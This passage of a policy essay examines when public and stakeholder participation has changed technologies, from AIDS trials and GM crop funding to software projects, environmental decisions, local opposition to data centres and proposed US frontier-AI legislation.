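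Still, the finding has practical content. What the Dutch workshops lacked was somebody who was about to choose something.

The scope of the decision also limits what stakeholder involvement can change. A laboratory researcher can decide which part of a dishwasher cycle to study, and a visiting social scientist can influence little beyond that choice. The Norwegian parliament, by contrast, could give every worker in the country a right to take part in design.

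Two successes fit this pattern less well. The Danish turbine owners published monthly output figures, and the Swedish union confederation TCO labelled good computer screens. Neither group needed a seat at a particular meeting, because thousands of buyers used the information to make their own decisions. A market can replace a decision point if buyers care about the same things as the people applying the pressure.

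### Power to refuse

The power to refuse or withhold something explains the levels less well. The islanders have a promise that the scientists will stop if they say no, which is more than most participants had, but their case is at level 2. The members of the public who voted on Anthropic's rules had no such power, but one of their principles reached Claude.

But developers will often take a convenient suggestion from anybody. Changes that insiders resisted are a better test of power, and outsiders won at least four of these:

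- AIDS activists got seats on the committees that chose trials, after officials had offered them a separate advisory group. Trials could not run without patients.
- Danish turbine owners got the state test station to publish its results, which manufacturers wanted to keep from competitors. Public money paid for the station.
- EPSRC's panel recommended delaying a balloon test that the research team then announced anyway, and the test did not go ahead. EPSRC was holding the money.
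- Supporters of outside evaluation helped to keep it in the European code against the industry's objections. A regulator with legal powers stood behind the code.

In all four cases, someone other than the developer controlled something the developer needed. Where the developer or employer controlled everything, the contested proposals failed. *Aftonbladet* bought the image-processing system but dropped the new organisation of work, and OpenAI refused to allow more tailored political content.

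The people who wanted a change did not always have the power to make it. Campaigners on discrimination and supporters of outside evaluation had the same regulator behind the code, but the chairs who wrote the text disagreed with the campaigners. The islanders, however, won a significant concession from scientists they could not compel. Stakeholders can do without formal power, but only while the developer is willing to cooperate.

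### Pressure from outside

Protest, publicity and political threats helped in several cases. AIDS activists demonstrated for a year before they got their committee seats. Norway's research council funded the metalworkers after hearing that members of parliament would want an explanation if it refused. When users protested against the removal of GPT-4o, OpenAI restored it within a day. The laboratory studies, the mouse project and Anthropic's experiment, however, produced changes without any protest. Fifteen rights holders' organisations pressed the drafters of the European code, but rights holders still thought its copyright rules were too weak.

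Pressure seems to have lasting effects when the people applying it gain a role in later decisions, as the AIDS activists did but the ChatGPT users did not.

Wynne makes the most ambitious claim for the effect of pressure, in a commentary on the laboratory studies. From about 1996 to 2004, British campaigners fought genetically modified (GM) crops, and some of them destroyed publicly funded field trials. In April 2004 the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), the main public funder of British plant science, published a review of its crop research. The review recommended that the council take public concerns into account, set British research apart from the agenda of the big seed and agrochemical companies, and give higher priority to non-GM work, while still using the latest plant genomics. A funding programme in 2007 began to put these recommendations into practice.

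Wynne calls this "uninvited public engagement". He reasons that funders shape a laboratory's work before any social scientist arrives to discuss it, by choosing which questions get money and whose needs count. When a funder changes its priorities, many laboratories change their experiments, and the change tends to outlast a one-off exercise. Getting scientists to think harder about their work may therefore not be enough to alter a technology's direction unless the funders and companies around them also change.

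He wants both protest and laboratory collaboration, and doesn't compare the two. He proposes trying the laboratory method on research councils and industrial sponsors. But protest had the wider reach, since the laboratory studies recorded mostly small changes in 20 laboratories, while the BBSRC review dealt with a whole field's public funding. Both are at level 2 on the scale of outcomes, because that level covers a wide range of effects.

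The first objection to the argument is that the protests may have had less influence than it implies. Wynne credits the protesters only in part, and says that they were not trying to redirect research funding. The council's scientists had to turn the protests into a policy, and they drew on social research about why people disliked GM crops. Wynne co-wrote some of that research, so he is partly judging the influence of his own work. Better genomics might also have made conventional breeding a more attractive subject even without the protests.

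There is also little evidence that the science changed. Wynne says the review stressed that the council had to "be seen to be responding" to the public, which a funder can do without changing much of its spending. He gives no figures for spending before and after.

Field trials are one way people find out what a crop does outdoors, so destroying them worsens the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on. Protesters can also block a line of research much more easily than they can choose what replaces it, and in this case a committee of scientists made that choice. Farmers in the Americas kept planting GM crops, so the change in British funding fell far short of changing the technology's course.

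Wynne is probably right that controversy can influence decisions that a guest in a laboratory can't. The link between the protests and the new priorities is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the balloon case.

### Hundreds of software projects

Far more cases come from software, where the early results were poor. Ives and Olson (1984), in *User Involvement and MIS Success*, concluded that nobody had convincingly shown a benefit from involving users, because so much of the research was flawed. Only 36% of the 22 studies they reviewed had found a positive effect. Results were better in Bano and Zowghi's later review of 87 studies from 1980 to 2012, of which 52 (60%) reported that involvement helped, 12 reported that it did harm, and 23 were uncertain.

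*Does Involving Users in Software Development Really Influence System Success?* (Abelein, Sharp and Paech, 2013) gathered 133 correlations from 86 studies and found that 92% were positive. It counted only statistically significant correlations, so a study that found no effect could not lower the figure. Leaving the uncertain studies out of Bano and Zowghi's count would similarly raise their figure from 60% to 81%.

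How the studies defined "success" also matters. Fifty of the 86 measured user satisfaction, while only 17 measured system quality and eight measured whether the project kept to its schedule and budget. For schedule and budget, the correlations with user participation in development ranged from −0.47 to 0.51, so participation was associated with better results in some studies and worse results in others. Jun He and William King found the same imbalance in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (2008), which combined 82 studies. They call participation "minimally-to-moderately beneficial", with a stronger effect on attitudes than on productivity. Hwang and Thorn are somewhat more positive in *The effect of user engagement on system success* (1999). Across 25 studies, they found a moderate correlation between participation and four measures, including system quality,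 but hardly any with the system's impact on individual users.

Users' satisfaction with a technology is weak evidence that they steered it. An employee who helped to choose a payroll system may like it better even if the design would have been identical without her. Liking it may also lead her to remember having more influence than she did. In *Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success*, Abelein and Paech (2013) point out that a correlation has no direction, and that they followed the direction each original study had assumed. The strongest correlation they found between the development process and success was 0.69, so even in the most favourable study, variation in the process was associated with just under half of the variation in success (0.69² ≈ 0.48).

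The participants in these studies were also unusual compared with those in the nine cases. Their participation could include leading the project team or choosing the hardware. The developers were usually building the system for the participants' own workplace and wanted them to use it. The results therefore apply fairly well to the Nordic graphic workers but rather badly to patients who never meet the chip designers.

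### Hundreds of environmental decisions

Research on environmental decisions comes closer to the question, because it looks at what authorities decided. Rose, Newig and Jager (2025), in *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?*, used 303 published cases from 23 democracies, such as river plans and incinerator permits. Three people read the account of each case and scored the written decision from −4 (the worst possible for the environment) to 4 (the best), with business as usual in the middle. They also scored how much real discussion took place, how much say participants had over the decision, and which interests took part.

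The table gives the main results for the 269 cases with enough data. Each figure is the change in the decision's score, in points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature, holding the other features constant. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Feature | All cases | Short-term problems | Long-term problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of deliberation | 0.31* | 0.20* | 0.53* |
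| Power given to participants | 0.18* | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Conservation interests represented | 0.19* | 0.28* | 0.06 |
| Economic interests represented | −0.18* | −0.24* | −0.10 |
| The authority's own environmental aims | 0.28* | 0.28* | 0.30* |

These effects are modest. On a scale that spans eight points, a process well above average in both deliberation and power would produce a decision about half a point better. In a second version of the analysis, the presence of ordinary citizens by itself made no measurable difference (0.03) to how green the decisions were, though there may be other good reasons to invite affected people.

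Rose and colleagues emphasize the contrast between the last two columns. In their interpretation, the result depends on whose interests are represented for short-term problems and on how well people deliberate for long-term ones. That would be encouraging for technology, whose effects can take decades to appear, but the gap between 0.20 and 0.53 is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could well be due to chance.

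Deliberation does better than power in Rose and colleagues' research. This is compatible with the four contested changes, despite the apparent contradiction, because every case in the research concerned a public decision. The data therefore can't show what happens when people deliberate well but no decision is pending. In the Dutch workshops, where that was the situation, very little happened. Good discussion probably helps most when an authority already has to act on a question.

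The score measures how good a decision was for the environment, regardless of who was responsible for it. A decision to build a dam would score poorly even if a participant had argued for the dam and won. The score also doesn't measure whether anyone carried out the decision.

### Why participation may look better than it is

The authority's own aims predict the decision almost as well as deliberation does. An earlier analysis from the same project, *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?* (Jager, Challies and colleagues, 2019), found strong correlations between participation and good environmental decisions, but most of them largely disappeared once it accounted for the authority's goals. Authorities that wanted a green outcome also tended to run more participatory processes. The effects of deliberation and of giving participants real influence remained.

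The same thing could easily have happened in the nine cases, where nobody could make the correction. Many of the hosts, such as the US laboratories and DSM, had agreed to take part. Willing hosts might have changed something even without stakeholder involvement, and their results are weak evidence about how unwilling developers would respond.

Organisers also tend to evaluate their own work, as they did in the Dutch workshops, the US laboratory studies and both AI companies' exercises. A survey of the field can have the same problem. *Mapping the Integrative Field* (Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2015) compares ways for outsiders to work with scientists, and it grew out of a network of people who do such work. Fisher and colleagues say that successful collaboration "demonstrably changes technical practice". By that standard, a change counts as success whether or not it helps anyone outside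 the laboratory.

Unpublished exercises can also distort the evidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 out of 100 exercises changed a decision. If organisers publish half of the successes and one in eight of the failures, readers will see ten of each and conclude that participation works half the time. Reviews have the same problem because they can only collect published cases. Agreement between reviews does not always add much evidence either. *Pathways to Implementation* also finds that participation improves environmental decisions, especially with intensive communication and delegated power, but it uses much the same cases as Rose and colleagues.

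The results also seem to depend on the method of study. Bano and Zowghi found that about 40% of the case studies they reviewed were positive, a lower share than for the research as a whole. Questionnaires pick up a general feeling that involvement went well, but a researcher who follows a project for a year is more likely to notice that the developers ignored the advice.

### Why slow effects may be missing

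Other weaknesses in the evidence lead us to underestimate the effects of participation. Van Merkerk's follow-up calls after two months came too soon to detect changes that had to wait for a new project. Norway's law on participation in design came four years after the metalworkers' project ended, so an evaluator who stopped when the project ended would have rated the project at level 1.

People also carry ideas into later jobs. A doctoral student who learned to ask who might object to an experiment may run a laboratory fifteen years later, and no study would connect that training to how the laboratory is run. Products that a company quietly dropped because it expected an objection are just as hard to count. If participation works mainly in these ways, short evaluations of single exercises will miss most of its value.

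But slow effects are also the easiest to claim, because organisers of almost any exercise could take credit for a change twenty years later, as the Swedish unions could for the later changes in workplaces. Organisers who expect a slow effect could make the claim testable by writing down at the start what should change, where and by when.

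## When and how people could be involved in frontier AI development

In the cases that changed most, people usually got involved when a new round of products was coming and someone was about to make a decision they could influence. Frontier AI development includes many such decisions. A product team can make or reverse some of them in an afternoon, while others commit a company for years or permanently. Whether people are early or late therefore depends on which part of the technology they want to change.

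### Where frontier AI is still easy to change

The table covers the stages of developing a model, from building the data centers to releasing the model. Only some companies take the last step, publishing the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). Anyone with suitable computers can then run and modify the model.

| Part | Who decides | When change is cheap | Cost of reversing it later | What affected people know |
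|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power | Technology companies, utilities, local and state governments | Before permits and construction | Often billions of dollars once a site exists | Local water supplies, noise, electricity bills |
| Training data | The developer's research staff | Before a training run | Usually a new run, since removing data from a trained model is unreliable | Whether material about them is private, wrong or used without permission |
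| Initial training | The developer's leaders and research staff | Before the run starts | Weeks or months, and often many millions of dollars | Little that bears on the technical choices |
| Post-training | Research and policy staff | With each new version | Much less than a new initial run | How a model's answers affect their health, work or safety |
| Tests before release | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators or a regulator | Before the company sets a launch date | A delay, or a withdrawal after launch | Which failures would hurt them most |
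| Product settings | Product teams | Almost any time | Usually hours or days | What daily use is like |
| Published weights | The developer's leaders | Only before publication | Nobody can recall the copies | How somebody could use a model against them |

Affected people have least to contribute to initial training. A tenant can explain how a screening program treated her, but that won't help an engineer decide how large a model should be. The AIDS activists had the same difficulty with basic biology after contributing successfully to drug trials. People can contribute more on training data, because they know things about their own writing and photographs that no engineer does, but they first have to find out that a developer has used this material.

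Companies build several versions of a model on one initial training run and later start another, so an objection that comes too late to change the data for one run could still affect the data for the next.

Developers can also correct some faults later. Post-training can teach a model to refuse a dangerous request even if its training data contained the answer. But once a company publishes the model's weights, other people can remove the refusals with further training.

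### Two decisions with different deadlines

The formula p·B − C (the chance of choosing the right change times its benefit, minus its cost) shows how much the timing of involvement can differ. Suppose one company is considering a chatbot setting that may encourage lonely people to keep talking, and another wants to publish the weights of a model that could produce fake images of real people. All the numbers in this example are invented.

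| Decision | When affected people have their say | p | B | C | p·B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Before launch | 0.2 | 50 | 1 | 9 |
| Setting | After three months of use | 0.9 | 45 | 2 | 38.5 |
| Weights | Before any release | 0.2 | 50 | 1 | 9 |
| Weights | After a three-month trial on the company's own computers | 0.6 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Weights | Three months after publication | 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 3.5 |

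The best time in the table to ask people about the setting is three months after release. By then they have learned what is wrong with it, the company can still change it easily, and only a tenth of the harm has happened. For the image model's weights, this is the worst time to ask. People know just as much about the model as they do about the setting, but B has fallen to 5 because a change can only make future versions safer.

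A trial on the company's own computers is the best of the three options for the weights, because the company can still switch the model off and people learn from seeing it in use. Waiting is worthwhile in this example as long as the loss from the delay is less than 21.

Publishing weights also has benefits that the example leaves out. Outside researchers can examine the model, and users don't depend on one company to keep it running. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who protested against its retirement could have kept using it. These benefits are a good reason to consult potential users as well as potential victims before publication, since the decision affects both.

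### Towns that can refuse a data centre

US communities opposing data centres are the clearest current example of affected people with the power to refuse. Technology companies need land, permits and grid connections, and public authorities control much of this. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that voters worry about water, electricity, noise and land use, though a data centre can also bring jobs and tax revenue. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds anger over pollution and utility costs, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years.

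*Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that there were 833 groups opposing data centers in 49 states in the first quarter of 2026. Three organisations have counted the projects affected, each using a different measure. Data Center Watch includes projects that opponents only delayed, both in *Q1 2026* (2026) and in its second-quarter figures, which appear in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) covers investment that companies cancelled after sustained local opposition. The climate company Relae counts projects that stopped because of such opposition, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026).

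| Source of the count | Period in 2026 | What it covers | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap News | July to September | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |
| Relae, in Johnson | July to September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

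All three counts rose sharply from 2025. Data Center Watch's first-quarter figure roughly matched its figure for all of the previous year. Relae had found only seven stopped projects in the third quarter of 2025. Heatmap's total for the third quarter of 2026 exceeded its total for all of 2025.

The exact amounts are less reliable. Heatmap's total for July to September is twice Relae's, and Heatmap thinks its figures are too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Heatmap and Data Center Watch also sell this kind of information, so they have some interest in making the opposition look important.

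Some of the projects might have failed anyway, since developers can propose more sites than they build. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports Relae's figures on how the 16 projects ended. Local governments formally denied seven, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five. Official refusals therefore account for 11, while the five withdrawals may have had other causes as well.

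In November 2026 voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists five full bans and 12 partial ones among the results. At least nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, but others gave residents lasting control. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or needs more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. This rule gives them firmer control than Nantucket's residents, who have only a scientist's promise to stop if they refuse.

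Some places have acted before anyone proposed a data centre there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause after developers approached neighbouring towns. Santa Fe County in New Mexico stopped new construction for 18 months while officials wrote land-use and environmental rules. On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause on new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts. The pause lasts one year, according to CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*. The state is studying the effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals, and plans to make developers contribute to grid upgrades, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

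A pause like this is a sensible response to the Collingridge dilemma, because officials can learn more before anyone spends billions on a building. But it also delays jobs and tax revenue for the town or state.

The cancelled projects are at level 2 because investment decisions changed. The bans and the conditions on electricity, water and money reach level 3 where they are binding, because they govern what companies may build. It is harder to say how many projects developers improved and then built, because the totals cover only projects that stopped or stalled.

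There is no sign yet of level 4. The largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, according to Heatmap. The $260 billion in cancellations that Heatmap counted for the year is not directly comparable, because a planned site may take years to build. A company can also try elsewhere. After Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in Hermantown, Minnesota, the city of Superior, just over the border in Wisconsin, adopted its own one-year pause but had no vote on Google's site. If companies look for places that are less able to refuse, successful opposition in one town could leave another worse off.

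Residents are also limited in what they can influence. They may reduce the computing power available, but they can't make a model more honest or stop a landlord from using it badly.

### Matching methods to decisions

Local permits work for data centres because each one has to be built in a particular place. Other parts of AI development need other methods, and the earlier cases give some idea of which ones fit.

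A researcher who joins a development team for several months could be useful when the team chooses training data or plans a training run. These choices are numerous and technical, and outsiders seldom hear about them until later. The researcher might ask which languages are missing, or whether anyone has checked how the data describes disabled people. The US laboratory studies suggest that some of these conversations would change small decisions, but that the researcher would have little chance of stopping a training run.

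A citizens' panel fits a release decision better, particularly a decision to publish weights. EPSRC's balloon panel is a good model in that it set written conditions in advance and the funder was withholding money. For AI, a regulator could withhold approval until the developer had answered the panel. If the company ran the panel itself, the panel members would depend on the company's goodwill.

The panel would need results from independent evaluators, because its members could not test a model themselves. But if the panel met before testing began, it could add to the developer's list of risks, so that the evaluators also looked for the failures that worry patients or tenants.

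Workers have the most leverage when their employer is about to introduce an AI system. A nurses' union could demand that a hospital turn off a feature that scores staff, or ask for a trial on one ward first. Such rights can cover any system, whoever makes it, as they do under Norwegian law. But the experience at *Aftonbladet* suggests that a union would need to bargain over how the hospital uses the system as well as how it is set up. Because the nurses would be bargaining with the hospital, the developer might ignore them unless many hospitals asked for the same change.

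A duty to respond in public would suit product settings and the written rules used in post-training better than a panel, which would be too slow to convene for every change. By a fixed date, the company would publish what people had asked for, what it decided and why. OpenAI has already explained publicly why it turned down some requests, but it chose which questions to ask and did not have to answer. A duty to respond would make it harder for a company to quietly drop a popular proposal, though it would not give anyone a veto.

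### What gets in the way inside companies

For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people, some from commercial AI laboratories and others specialists in public participation. The practitioners generally thought that participation would help make AI better for society, but they described several obstacles. It takes a lot of time and money. The people who try it are scattered across a company, so teams seldom learn from each other's experience. Staff worry about exploiting participants, and companies have little reason to be open about what they have done. Groves and colleagues concluded that participants got no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the laboratories.

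Twelve interviews are a small sample, but Google's ethics workshops also met obstacles, even with teams that had volunteered. Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises show that a company can overcome the problem of cost when it wants to, but the exercises didn't give participants any power over the decision.

The interviewees also mentioned a more basic problem, the lack of a clear context. Participation usually begins by working out who will use a system and whom it will affect. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can't be done for a foundation model, which other products build on and which is meant to work everywhere. If nearly everyone is affected, a company can invite a sample of the public, but a thousand people with a few minutes each can't explain what matters in a cancer ward, a newsroom and a bank.

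Safety engineers have a similar difficulty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that risk planning normally starts with a system's purpose, operating environment and likely users. Planners also decide at this stage which stakeholders to involve and how much risk to accept. Ziosi and colleagues leave consultation out of their review to keep it manageable, so the review offers little guidance on how to consult stakeholders.

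Suresh and colleagues propose adding a layer between the general model and the finished product, where people from one field, such as medicine, finance or journalism, develop shared tools, standards and rules. Patients and doctors, for example, could draw up requirements once for use in many medical products. Each specific use would then have its own round of participation.

This solves much of the problem of whom to invite. It also resembles the more successful cases, in which the Nordic graphic workers knew newspaper production and the turbine owners knew turbines. It may not solve the problem of power, for the reason CDT gave in the dispute over the European code. If doctors discover that a model causes the same fault in every medical product, only the model's developer can fix it. The domain groups would have more influence if developers had to run the groups' tests before releasing a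 new model, and had to publish the results.

The argument also applies only to the parts of AI that affect an identifiable community, such as the neighbours of a data centre, the writers and photographers whose work is in a training set, or the employees who work with an AI system. The affected community is hardest to define for decisions about a general model's abilities, which may also be the most dangerous decisions.

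### Rules that are still being written

In late 2026, the US Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials set safety standards. It would also let them limit how fast capabilities grow.
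- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations for testing.
- The FRONTIER Act would also use independent testers but would set no binding federal safety standards.

In this comparison, only officials, evaluators and developers have defined roles. Ordinary people would benefit from the tests but would have no say in whether a model is released. The closest thing to a direct role for them is a part of the SAFE AI Act that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This could help people whom a model has already harmed.

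The public could probably still comment on the Commerce Department's general standards, unless Congress made an exception. US law normally requires agencies to publish a proposed regulation, accept comments from anyone and answer the significant ones. That requirement would not usually cover the approval of a single model, which is where a citizens' panel could add most. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so states could also experiment with their own panels.

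Congress has heard more from some groups than from others. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he has spent four years learning about AI from "experts, companies and researchers". Anthropic circulated its own draft of a federal bill to lawmakers, and the draft became public in October 2026. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the journalist Hashim (2026) thinks the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A company that can give lawmakers a finished draft has an advantage over people who can only comment on someone else's.

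Campaigners have concentrated on independent evaluation instead of a public role. In September 2026, advocacy groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and room for stronger state laws. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they also complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". Better information would help people take part, but the letter contained no request for Congress to give them a say in release decisions.

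The White House has moved faster on audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The bill is still a discussion draft, so adding a role for the public would take little effort now. It would be much harder once the regulator had hired its evaluators and settled into a routine.

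OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed a different kind of decision point. In November 2026 they called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The limits would change over time.

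This would be an agreement among laboratories, so the public would have a role only if governments or the companies themselves chose to create one. Outsiders would also have little to say about the suggested measure, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, because nobody outside a laboratory has experience of it in daily life. But development would stop at each limit until somebody judged the safeguards, and citizens could take part in that judgement even if engineers chose the measure.

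In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock warn that governments may act too early and lock in poor rules, or wait until they can no longer act effectively. They recommend that governments build the ability to regulate now, before they know which rules they need, through reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, testing and definitions that officials can update quickly. Like Collingridge, they want to make later action easier. Their recommendations include no role for the public, but their reasoning supports one. They stress that institutions take a long time to build, and so does a citizens' panel, because somebody has to recruit the members, explain the technology to them and establish whom they advise. A government that waits for an alarming model before it starts setting up a panel will probably have to decide without one.

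### Speed, secrecy, expertise and competition

Developers have four main reasons to resist such involvement. The first is speed. Winter and Bullock point out that AI capabilities advance in months, whereas earlier technologies took decades to spread. A company that held a new public dialogue before each release might still be discussing one model when the next was ready.

Delay is a strong objection to one-off exercises but a weaker one to standing bodies. A panel that already exists can set conditions before training begins and then check whether the developer has met them, which might add little delay. Many product settings don't need advance consultation, since a company can change them after people complain. Delay is most needed before a company publishes a model's weights, and it may be well justified there.

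Secrecy is a harder problem. A developer can't describe a new way of attacking computer systems at a public meeting, and it has reasonable grounds for protecting its research from competitors. Courts handle some similar problems by letting jurors hear evidence in private. Similarly, evaluators could explain their results privately to a small panel, which could then publish its reasons without the dangerous details. The panel's members would still depend on the evaluators to tell them what mattered.

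Companies can also use secrecy for convenience. Data Center Watch reports that agreements preventing officials from discussing proposed data centres have led to calls for more disclosure, and that some states now restrict such agreements. To judge a project, residents need to know how much water it will use, but not the company's trade secrets.

The objection about expertise is right about initial training but much less convincing about release. Evaluators can estimate how often a model helps somebody make a weapon or gives bad medical advice. Deciding how much of that risk to accept in return for the benefits is partly a question of values, on which engineers have no special authority. The lay people in EPSRC's dialogue could not have designed a nanoscale device, but they had good reasons for not wanting one that took decisions away from patients. A short survey would be a poor way to ask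 such questions, because people need time to understand the trade-offs.

Competition is the most serious objection to public participation. Unlike Esvelt's mouse project, frontier AI has several rival developers. A company that delays a model for a citizens' panel may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the public may get a similar model anyway. Rules that bind every developer in a country remove much of this disadvantage, which is one reason to make participation part of a regulator's decision instead of leaving it to each company. Such rules can't bind a foreign laboratory that publishes its model weights, although a government may be able to restrict products that use those weights.

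Companies can explain in public why they refused a proposed rule, test a model on problems that patients have described, or let users help choose the default settings. None of these steps requires holding back a model while rivals release theirs, so competition is less of an excuse for not taking them.
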